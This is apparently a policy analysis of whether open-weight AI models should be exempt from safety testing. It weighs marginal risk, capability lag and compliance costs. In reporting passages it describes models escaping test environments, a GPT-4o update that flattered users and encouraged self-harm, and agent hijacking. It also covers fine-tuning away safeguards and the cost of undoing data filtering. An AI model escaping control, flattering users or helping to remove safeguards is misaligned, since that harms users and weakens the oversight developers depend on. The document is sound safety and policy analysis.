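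The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 proposal shows that supporters of open weights can accept safety requirements. Its "safe harbor" protects companies from antitrust law, not from safety rules. Leading laboratories want Congress to let them cooperate against security threats, including theft of their models and distillation by Chinese companies, without being accused of collusion. In exchange for this protection, laboratories would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, but only after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute wants a regular schedule because American companies now release open models one at a time and at their own discretion, so developers can't plan around them.

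The proposal rewards openness while still requiring the test, but it has weaknesses. A laboratory that doesn't need to cooperate with its rivals could refuse the deal, and relaxing antitrust law is an awkward way to increase competition. Someone would have to define "capable", or companies could meet the schedule with models nobody wants. These are problems with the reward, and they don't suggest that open models would need an exemption from testing to deliver their benefits.

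Defenders can answer that a 30-day review is rarely as harmless in practice as it looks on paper. The government might extend it, or use it to punish a company it dislikes. The restrictions on Fable 5, a closed model, gave developers some reason for that fear. These objections are serious, but they also apply to reviews of closed models. The remedy would be a fixed deadline, published criteria and a right to release the model if officials don't finish in time.

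### Volunteers, academics and the cost of compliance

One of the defenders' most sympathetic arguments is that regulation would burden volunteers and academics. A company can hire people to deal with regulators, but a few researchers who publish a model for others to study may have nobody to do it, and they might not publish if the duties are heavy enough.

How often this would happen depends on where the thresholds are. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion weights. With the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, it would reach the European Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model only after training on a very large amount of text:

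10^23 ÷ (6 × 2.7 billion) ≈ 6.2 trillion tokens

A small research model that reaches the lower threshold with about 6.2 trillion training tokens would need a hundred times as many, about 620 trillion, to reach the systemic-risk threshold. Small research models therefore avoid the heaviest duties without any exemption for openness. The exemption helps models between the two thresholds. A group of universities that trained a model with 30 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens would use about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a free licence, the group would escape the documentation duties, but so would a large company that released a model of the same size.

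Chae and colleagues think the burden of disclosure is small, since their proposed safety card consists mostly of information a developer should already have, such as which other models it used. They also warn that an overlong form can crowd out useful information. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that researchers record how burdensome and how informative each safety evaluation is. A regulator could then choose the least burdensome of several equally effective tests. This would reduce the burden on every developer, including those with no legal department, without exempting any of them from testing.

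Compliance costs can also protect the largest companies from competition. If a review cost every developer $2 million, it would take 0.2% of annual revenue from a company that earns $1 billion and 20% from one that earns $10 million. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could entrench the leading companies by making it harder for others to release models. Brookings shares this worry about a market dominated by a few closed developers.

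The danger is greatest when a rule requires something that only a closed developer can do. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel and colleagues make this complaint about the monitoring duties in California's SB 1047. The defenders have a strong case for changing those duties. But the $2 million review would be just as hard on a small closed developer, so relief from that cost should depend on a company's size or income. Relief could also come from a public body that tests models free of charge.

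Atkinson would allow a narrow exemption for research. To qualify, an institution would have to:

- be a non-profit
- have scientific research, not product development, as its main purpose
- release its work only for non-commercial use, on terms that require others to share their versions in the same way
- give access only to verified researchers

These conditions are almost the reverse of the EU's. The AI Act denies an exemption to developers that forbid commercial use, while Atkinson's proposal would deny one to developers that permit it. The EU wants businesses to build on open models, whereas Atkinson wants to protect science without letting companies profit from unlawfully gathered data. His last condition would also exclude open-weight models, since anyone can download them. An academic group that published its weights would therefore lose its exemption unless it persuaded what he calls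 "an appropriate democratic body" to make an exception.

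## The case for stricter rules on open weights

Supporters of stricter rules agree with defenders of exemptions that publishing a model's weights is a relevant difference. They think it calls for more care before release, because a developer can do little to correct a mistake afterwards. Their position has to pass the same tests as an exemption.

### What a developer gives up

Once the weights are public, a developer can't recall them, protect the safeguards from tampering, monitor use or make anyone install a fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August,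 which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month.

According to the same paper, people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material are now modified open-weight image models.

Safeguards can also weaken without anyone intending it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe. A shop that adapts an open model to answer customers' questions could end up with a model that refuses less than the original, and might never notice. Their framework also describes how a flaw in an open model spreads to every product built on it, and each company then has to install the fix separately.

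### A flaw found after a month

An example with invented numbers shows what the ability to correct a model is worth. Two equally capable models, one closed and one open, have the same number of users and the same flaw, which causes ten serious accidents a month. Both developers discover it one month after launch and have a fix ready immediately. The closed developer corrects the model for everyone, so the flaw causes ten accidents in total. The open developer publishes a corrected version, but 40% of users keep the old one for the other eleven months of the year:

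10 + (11 × 40% × 10) = 54 accidents

If only 5% of users kept the old version, the total would be about 16. The harm from an irreversible release therefore depends heavily on how many people update, and the developer of an open model can rarely observe that. The example also assumes that users want the fix. Someone who uses a flaw to commit crimes will keep the old version on purpose.

Defenders of open weights could reply that outsiders would find the flaw sooner if they could inspect the model. Suppose they found it after a quarter of a month:

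2.5 + (11.75 × 40% × 10) = 49.5 accidents

Earlier discovery helps only a little here, because most of the accidents happen after the fix is available.

By the same numbers, testing matters more before an open release. If an extra test lowered the chance of such a flaw from 10% to 5%, it would prevent an average of 0.5 accidents for the closed model (5% × 10) and 2.7 for the open one (5% × 54). A regulator could reasonably require a test for the open model that would be too expensive to justify for the closed one.

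The open developer could also have offered the model through an API for the first month, corrected the flaw, and then published the weights. The flaw would have caused ten accidents instead of 54, but the public would have waited a month for the benefits of open weights. This would not have worked for a flaw that appears only when people fine-tune the model, unless the API allowed fine-tuning.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

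In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework that applies this reasoning to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the best models. It adapts an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of the precautions in the earlier framework depended on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or undo a release, and the new framework replaces them with others that don't.

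Developers are supposed to judge the risk of a release along four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | What open release changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight | The model can end up anywhere, from a bank to an unregulated private project |
| Threat source | The people, faults and accidents that could lead to harm | Every kind of user gets access at once, and the developer can't exclude any |
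| Enabling capability | What the model can do that makes a particular harm possible | The developer has to consider what others could get out of the model by modifying it |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover from it | Defenders get the model too, and can adapt it to their needs |

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much danger society can absorb. A release is unacceptable if it creates more danger than society can absorb, so whether a release is acceptable can change even if the model doesn't. For example, if every company that makes DNA to order began checking its orders for dangerous sequences, a model that can provide a lot of information about viruses might become safe enough to publish.

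Tse and colleagues divide threat sources into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to the original developer. Modifying the largest models takes expertise and a lot of computing power, which ordinary users don't have. But they may not need either, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model for anyone to download.

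An evaluation trigger is a test result that requires a developer to take further precautions. Tse and colleagues want more conservative triggers for open weights because a closed developer's filters and account checks stop some misuse before it does harm. Without these safeguards, the same capability is more likely to lead to harm, so precautions should start at a lower level. They think the triggers might later rise if users of open models become good at finding and reporting threats.

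This approach could count one danger twice. Developers are supposed to measure what a skilled outsider could achieve by modifying the model, then apply a lower trigger partly because outsiders can modify it. Meta avoids the problem by keeping its thresholds the same and testing open models after further training. If a developer has already run such tests, a lower trigger should reflect only the other things it loses by releasing the weights, such as its logs and its power to close accounts. The framework doesn't specify how much lower the trigger should be and leaves developers to weigh the four dimensions by judgement, so two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

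That judgement places a model in one of three zones. Developers can publish green models in full and must suspend the release of red ones. Yellow models are tolerable only with precautions, and open and closed models differ most in this zone because many of the usual precautions end when the weights are public. The framework therefore recommends releasing yellow models in stages, giving access only to vetted researchers, or offering an API while evaluation continues. Tse and colleagues also warn that many releases can add up to a serious increase in risk even if each looks acceptable by itself.

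They deliberately leave loss of control and systemic risks out of their list of risks that openness makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it worsens either. Developers should still test for loss of control, which has its own limits in the earlier framework, but they have no reason to apply stricter limits to open models. Recent incidents fit this view. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment, and described similar breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, most of which were closed models.

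Those incidents give some evidence of how often models misbehave, but little of how well a developer could respond. If a widely used model began to ignore instructions to stop, its developer could switch it off if it were closed, but copies of an open model would keep running. The example of the 54 accidents applies to this kind of flaw as much as to any other. Tse and colleagues have good grounds for not assuming that open models are more likely to escape control. Their reason for leaving the risk out is weaker when recovery is considered, though they promise to add it if new evidence shows that openness makes it worse.

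### Openness in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, had already proposed matching a model's openness to the safety its developer can demonstrate. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only vetted researchers could download it, after applying much as they do for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, without obtaining its weights. If none of this made a model safe enough, the developer should not release it.

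The three authors want common standards because developers now make these decisions alone. In May 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on its closed model Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek updated its R1 model the same month, and by July R1, which anyone could download, had a higher score than Opus 4 on an index of general capability. The index didn't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous, but one company had treated its model as a possible weapons risk while another gave away a model of similar general ability.

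The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but refuse to treat that as evidence of safety. They are right, although it isn't evidence of danger either. With so little evidence, it makes sense to compare the possible mistakes. A developer who waits too long can still release the weights, but can't recall them once they are out.

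Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is completely safe, however, and a government that demanded such proof would have to ban every open release. The tiers work only if someone decides how much risk is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds, and suggest that developers write a "safety case", a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence.

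The tier for vetted researchers also offers less protection than it seems. In early 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Any researcher who downloads the weights can leak them, so the developer has already given up much of its ability to reverse the decision. A sandbox avoids this problem but prevents researchers from working independently of the developer. Someone also has to pay for the sandbox, which would be easier for Meta than for a university group.

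### Whether safeguards last

If safeguards survived tampering, much of the case for stricter rules would disappear. Researchers often measure a safeguard's durability by the number of fine-tuning steps it survives. Each step runs the model on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.

Developers add most safeguards late in training, by teaching an otherwise finished model to refuse certain requests or trying to make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. *Open Technical Problems* reviews dozens of studies of such methods. The methods' inventors often report that a safeguard withstood thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers tested the methods, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, and many failed within dozens. Those that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

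The paper also looked at what developers reported about safeguards designed for open weights, covering one popular open model released in 2025 from each of ten organisations. Six of the ten mentioned removing unsafe training data, and only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately modified model, for gpt-oss. None mentioned training meant to resist tampering. The developers may have done more than they wrote down, and some have improved since, as Meta's tests of retrained models show. But a regulator reading those documents could not have told whether most of the safeguards would last.

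Filtering the training data works better, because the model never learns the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text that software had filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. They then asked the models harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

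The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. They also did not regain the dangerous knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless text, which quickly undid the other safeguards. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question, and none of the defences held in the most demanding test.

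In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering training data still works as models grow. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, and token filtering withstood hostile fine-tuning ten times better than a leading unlearning method.

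These studies compare safeguards with one another. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to undo data filtering. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viral proteins and barely affected other tasks.

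Further training restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end Nvidia processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. The original training had used 315 billion tokens, so by the usual estimate it took:

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Restoring the ability took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 0.4% of that. Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. A single run would take about ten hours on one processor and cost $50, at $5 an hour, if the person had suitable data and knew how to use it.

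So filtering can be at least ten times as durable as other safeguards and still be cheap to undo. The cost does rise with the size of the model. If it rose in proportion to the number of weights, a model as large as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion, would cost about:

$50 × (816 ÷ 6.9) ≈ $5,900

This cost is only a rough guess, since nobody has run the experiment on a model of that size. It would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal gang, and if one person pays it and shares the result, others don't have to. Data may be a greater obstacle than money. *Open Technical Problems* treats whether the difficulty of obtaining suitable data would stop many people as an open question.

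Filtering also seems to work for whole fields of science, but less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking is especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and researchers don't yet know whether filtering could remove a model's ability to help attackers but not defenders. Trump's order calls for testing models' cyber capability, so filtering, the most durable safeguard available, may do little about the risk that most concerns the White House.

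### What CAISI found in Chinese models

Safeguards can also be weak before anyone tampers with them. The US government's CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models as their developers released them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found mixed results for a model that Z.AI published in June:

- GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 requests for help with hacking that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose.
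- It did not refuse any of ten longer tasks that involved developing attacks on software flaws without such an openly malicious purpose.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only the wording of requests and left the model's safety training intact. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct.

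Other Chinese models have done worse. An August 2026 commentary in Just Security describes a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. The commentary's author wants the United States to take direct action against Chinese AI developers, and CAISI is an American agency testing foreign competitors. Those interests are a reason to check the results, which is possible because the weights are public.

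The results are weaker evidence about openness itself. CAISI compared open Chinese models with closed American ones, so the gap could reflect the developers' priorities as much as how they released their models. CAISI also tested the American models with the filters their customers encounter, but ran GLM-5.2 without any, as someone with a downloaded copy might. This fairly compares what users can get, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model more carefully. GLM-5.2's lead over other Chinese models and Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open suggest that open developers can do better if they try.

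CAISI also noted that Z.AI had not published its own results on GLM-5.2's safeguards. Five months later, Z.AI's framework recommended releasing detailed evaluation data with the weights. The company had already been more careful with GLM-5.3, but its record shows why a recommendation may not be enough. The findings support requiring every developer to test its safeguards and publish the results. They support an extra duty for open weights only because a developer that finds a weakness after release can't correct every copy.

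GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document are meant to make the model act against its user. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. Users have no reason to remove a safeguard that protects them, so open release should weaken it much less than safeguards meant to protect other people from the user. A stricter rule for open weights should therefore focus on safeguards that a user might want to remove.

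### Closed models fail too

The safeguards on closed models are unreliable. MacCarthy argues that people can get around them by fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford point out that people have also found cheap ways around the classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers.

A determined person can get past the safeguards of either an open or a closed model, but it is usually easier with an open one, because they can try as often as they like without anyone noticing or closing their account.

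After a safeguard fails, the developer of a closed model has remedies that the developer of an open model lacks. Suppose a journalist publishes a phrase that makes a closed model explain how to sabotage a water plant. The developer can block the phrase for everyone that afternoon, search its logs for people who used it, and close their accounts. The developer of an open model can do none of this for copies that people run themselves.

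This advantage exists only if a closed developer uses its powers. If a company keeps no logs or ignores reports of abuse, its model may in practice be little safer than one with public weights, though a regulator can still tell it to start monitoring.

If someone steals a closed model's weights and posts them online, its developer is in the same position as one that published them deliberately. In January 2024, a version of an unreleased Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. If a thief keeps the weights secret instead, far fewer people will have the model, but they could include a hostile government, which may be more dangerous than thousands of ordinary users.

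A closed model that might be stolen is still different from an open one, because a company can make theft less likely, while publishing the weights guarantees that anyone can get them. The risk of theft justifies rules like SB 53's on the security of unreleased weights. A developer with poor security should also have to test its model on the assumption that outsiders may one day be able to modify it.

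To be consistent, lawmakers who require tests of modified open-weight models would also have to require similar tests of closed models that customers can fine-tune through an API. Otherwise, they would exempt the companies that sell this access from a precaution their products also need.

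## How much risk an open release adds

Exemptions and stricter rules both depend on how much danger an open release adds. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, publishing one more model changes little, however dangerous it would be if it were the only one. Researchers call the added danger marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose criminals defraud 1,000 people a year with fake emails. A developer publishes a model, and the following year the criminals defraud 1,030 people, 400 of them with the model's help. If nothing else has changed, the marginal risk is 30 victims, not 400, because the criminals would have defrauded the other 370 anyway.

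### Six steps

Nobody can observe the world without the release, so the second half of the subtraction is always an estimate. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divided the work into six steps, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
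2. Describe how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from fraudulent emails to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They point out that this doesn't make the six wrong, but none of those studies shows by itself that open models have made society less safe.

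They then applied the steps to two threats and reached opposite results. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used free tools for this for years, defenders could use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which already had real victims. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open image model could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use it, even on a phone.

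So a release's marginal risk has to be estimated separately for each threat, and each estimate can go out of date. The low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This may be a sign that the estimate is out of date, though open-source agent software can run on a closed model.

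The framework has gaps that its creators acknowledge. It doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, can't account for unforeseen dangers, and covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents.

### Compared with what

The added risk also depends on what people would use if the developer did not publish the model. Suppose testers split people with modest computer skills into groups, give each group a different kind of help, and ask them to break into a practice network. The numbers in this example are invented.

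| Help available | Share who break in | Difference made by the new open model (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 5% | +10 points |
| A closed model with its safeguards working | 9% | +6 points |
| The best open model already public | 12% | +3 points |
| The same closed model with its safeguards bypassed | 25% | −10 points |

A critic could truthfully report that the new model triples the success rate compared with web search, and its developer could truthfully report an increase of three points over existing open models. The comparison with web search shows how much AI has changed the danger overall, which matters when legislators decide whether to impose a duty at all, while the comparison with existing open models shows what this release would change.

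Defenders of an open-weight exemption need to compare publishing a model with offering the same model through an API, which neither of these comparisons quite does. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API version would be safe, because its safeguards can fail. In the table, a criminal gains six points from the open model if they don't know how to bypass those safeguards, and nothing if they do.

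Whether a model refuses dangerous requests therefore matters as much as its capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

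An open release can also make closed models less safe. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, without the developer watching. A comparison that treats the risk from closed models as fixed would leave out this added risk.

### The US government's conclusion in 2024

NTIA based its July 2024 report on marginal risk. It counted a risk from open weights only if that risk was greater than those from closed weights, from other technology or smaller models, and from weights already in circulation. After reading 332 public comments, the agency concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that the government should restrict open weights or that it would never need to. It recommended collecting evidence, comparing it with agreed warning levels, and restricting access or taking other measures if the risks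 grew.

NTIA decided not to restrict open weights yet, but that decision offers little support for exempting them from testing. NTIA wanted the government to encourage standards for audits and disclosure, and to require audits if appropriate, for both open and closed models. It also saw a weakness in waiting for proof, because evidence that would justify restricting a dangerous capability might appear only after someone had released a model with it.

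In 2024 NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. But Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains it had seen.

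NTIA had suggested watching the best closed models for early warning, since open models would probably match them within months or years. It also asked the government to measure the delay, which CAISI now does. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, and about as capable at hacking as one from February. This doesn't prove that restrictions are now warranted. But anyone who cites the 2024 report against testing open models is relying on a judgement about much weaker models, and NTIA itself asked for more measurement.

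### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking an open model's score and looking for the date when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that combines many general tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap was:

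64 + 29 = 93 days

The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so any figure for it needs a date. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

In cybersecurity the gap seems to be larger. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, using an index that the research group Epoch AI built from several hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Some scores on the index come from only a few tests. The 6-7 month estimate dates from October, but Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August, when the gap would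 have been about two months shorter.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes more controlled tests of an earlier model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst could manage to work that needs ten years' experience, it matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't show that a model could get as far against a well-protected company. For most of 2025, AISI's comparable figure for the lag behind closed models was six to ten months.

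Other measures give other answers. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, used data on how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails more than half the time. It found a gap of 4.4 months. The closed models' limit was doubling every 5.5 months, so at any one time they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a seven-month gap between open and closed models in reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. But Axios reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known software flaws, and beat two of the best closed models of the time, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn flaws into attacks.

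| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |

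An exemption that covers hacking risk should be based on the cyber figures, which are mostly larger. But even seven months is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

### What a model can do from behind

The number of months by which an open model trails the best closed models doesn't show how dangerous it is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with the web browser Firefox. Firefox's programmers publish fixes for security flaws before the fixed version reaches users, and anyone who reads a fix can work out what the flaw was. Epoch AI's researchers gave some of these fixes to GLM-5.3, an open model that was more than six months behind the best closed models at the time. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. One attack let a website copy files from the computer of any Firefox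 user who opened it.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that such skills add as much danger as people feared. In April, several commentators had warned of disaster if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview. In early October, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 was now as capable, that anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, and that little had visibly changed. A wave of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of the month, he largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, someone using the Firefox attack would still have to lure people to the website.

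His argument usefully checks a prediction against events, but the check is weaker than it looks. GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so the public may not yet have had an open model as strong as Mythos Preview. Attacks that criminals want to hide may also take longer than a month or two to discover. The October flaws don't prove the opposing view either, since researchers and criminals can look for flaws with closed models too.

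### Testing for the worst case

Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate the danger by modifying it as a well-equipped criminal might after the release. OpenAI tried this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the modified versions did not reach its threshold for high capability.

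OpenAI also compared the results with those of existing models. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. So OpenAI had evidence that the release would add little risk beyond what existing models already posed.

The study is limited because OpenAI wanted to publish the model and also chose the tests, the threshold and the amount of training. Others may since have found better ways to bring out dangerous skills. The result also applies only to gpt-oss, and open models a year later were far more capable. Meta's newer tests of retrained models aren't independent either, since Meta runs them itself. AISI's tests are independent, but they don't cover the worst case. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated their capabilities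 slightly.

Still, OpenAI had to test gpt-oss before it could argue that the model added little risk. A developer that skips such tests can't know whether its own model also adds little risk, so low marginal risk is an awkward reason for an exemption from testing.

### When small additions add up

Like Tse and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues warn that acceptable additions can add up. Suppose criminals using AI cause 100 serious incidents a year. A regulator allows any release that adds less than 5% to the risk from models already public. Twelve developers publish models one after another, and each adds 4%:

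100 × 1.04^12 ≈ 160 incidents

Every release passed, yet the number of incidents has risen by 60%. The regulator could instead compare each model with the original 100 incidents and stop when the total increase exceeds 10%. The third release would fail, since it would bring the total to about 112. But if the regulator adopts this rule only after eleven releases, there will already be about 154 incidents, and blocking the twelfth will prevent only six. Its developer could fairly complain of being punished for other developers' releases.

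The result also depends on defences standing still. If better security cut the risk by 4% after each release, the total would hardly change:

100 × (1.04 × 0.96)^12 ≈ 98 incidents

Each of several releases can have zero marginal risk even though together they cause harm. Suppose two developers plan to publish equally capable models on the same day. Either model alone would raise the number of incidents from 100 to 110, and so would both together, because criminals need only one. Each developer can correctly say that its own release adds no incidents, given the other, although the two releases together add ten.

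The 4% is a reasonable figure for a single developer to consider when deciding whether to publish. But an exemption applies to all twelve releases, so legislators should ask how many of the 60 extra incidents the duty would have prevented.

### From "open models lag" to "exempt open models"

Weaker models need less supervision, as defenders of an exemption can argue by pointing to the gap, but that doesn't justify exempting models for being open. Suppose a government requires independent testing of every model that scores at least 160 (an invented threshold) on Epoch AI's cyber index. The scores below are real.

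| Model | Weights | Score | Must be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 157 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 160 | Yes, unless exempt |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 162 | Yes |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 165 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 171 | Yes |

GLM-5.3 is 11 points behind Opus 5.5, but it has reached the level at which the government considered testing necessary. The existence of a stronger model doesn't make it any less able to attack a network. If the government had set the threshold at 165, GLM-5.3 would not have needed testing, and an exemption would have made no difference. An exemption therefore matters only for models that reach the threshold, and their lag behind a stronger model is not a reason to exempt them.

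Even a threshold that rises with the best closed model would exempt every model that stays below it, open or closed, so the rule would still not need to mention weights.

The lag is best used to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can act before everyone else gets similar capabilities. If companies fix their software during those months, a model that would have been dangerous in April may do much less harm in October. Governments therefore have good reason to raise their thresholds when defences have improved. But a closed model launched in October would face the same defences, so the higher threshold should apply to it too.

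Open models trail the best closed models by three to seven months. If legislators set the threshold at the level of today's best closed model and the gap stayed the same, open models would reach it within a year. So legislators also can't justify leaving open models out just to keep a law short, as they might if they expected none to reach the threshold for many years.

### Crude thresholds and costly tests

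Real thresholds are less precise than a score of 160. NTIA mostly left models with fewer than ten billion weights out of its report, and acknowledged that newer models below that size can match older ones above it. The EU's threshold for training compute can also misclassify models. Such errors might affect open developers more, because their best models are more likely to be close to the threshold, where a crude measure can misclassify them, while the best closed models are well above it.

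That is a fair complaint about thresholds, but an exemption for open weights is a poor remedy. It would free open models that the threshold caught correctly as well as those it caught by mistake, and it would not help a small developer whose closed model was misjudged in the same way. A better remedy is to let any developer show that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, as the EU does.

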